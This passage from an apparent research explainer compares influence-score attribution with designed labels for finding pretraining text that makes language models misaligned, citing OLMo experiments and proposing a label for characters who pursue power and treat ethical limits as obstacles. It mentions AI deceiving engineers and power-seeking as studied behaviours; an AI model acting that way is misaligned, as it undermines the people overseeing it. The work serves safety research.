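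The comparison slightly favours influence scores, because the researchers calculated them from the model's answers to the test questions, while WildGuard did not use those questions. But the scores worked equally well when the researchers calculated them from only half of the questions.

The most influential examples also differed between models. Rankings from two runs of the same model scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. Rankings from different models mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.6 on bad car advice, and some were opposite on career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores was generally less effective than using OLMo's own scores.

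Paulo and colleagues tried to turn the influence scores into readable categories. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but the relationship was only moderate. Selecting examples by these ratings also changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

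### Designed and discovered categories

Designed labels have the advantage that people can read and dispute them. An auditor can apply the label "deceives engineers" to C4 and to a 2026 crawl, correct both counts for errors and compare them. The auditor can also apply it before anyone trains a model. An influence score is meaningful only for the model and behaviour used to calculate it, and researchers using these scores can only start from misbehaviour that a model already shows.

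But designed labels reflect what their makers already suspected. Someone worried about stories of rebellious AIs would have had little reason to label sarcastic political blogs or a story about thirst in a desert. Researchers noticed both through attribution. Until controlled training confirms that such text matters, researchers can use attribution to form hypotheses but not to replace labels.

Scale is another reason to turn discoveries into labels. Vetter and colleagues needed up to eight days to scan a million pages with Gemma 3. At that rate, the 1.26 billion documents in Dolma 3 would take about 28 years on the same hardware. A small classifier as fast as Essential AI's could label them in about 5,000 GPU-hours.

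An auditor could combine the approaches by reading the pages that attribution finds and defining what they have in common. According to Vetter and colleagues, most of the harmful features involve pursuing power and treating ethical limits as obstacles. A label could therefore record whether a text shows a character doing this, and whether the character is a human or an AI. Annotators who hadn't seen the attribution results could test the definition on new pages, and a classifier could then apply it to the corpus.

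The final training experiment should use a model that played no part in finding the category. Otherwise, the label may describe a quirk of the model used to find it. This is a real possibility because Paulo and colleagues' models differed so much in their rankings.
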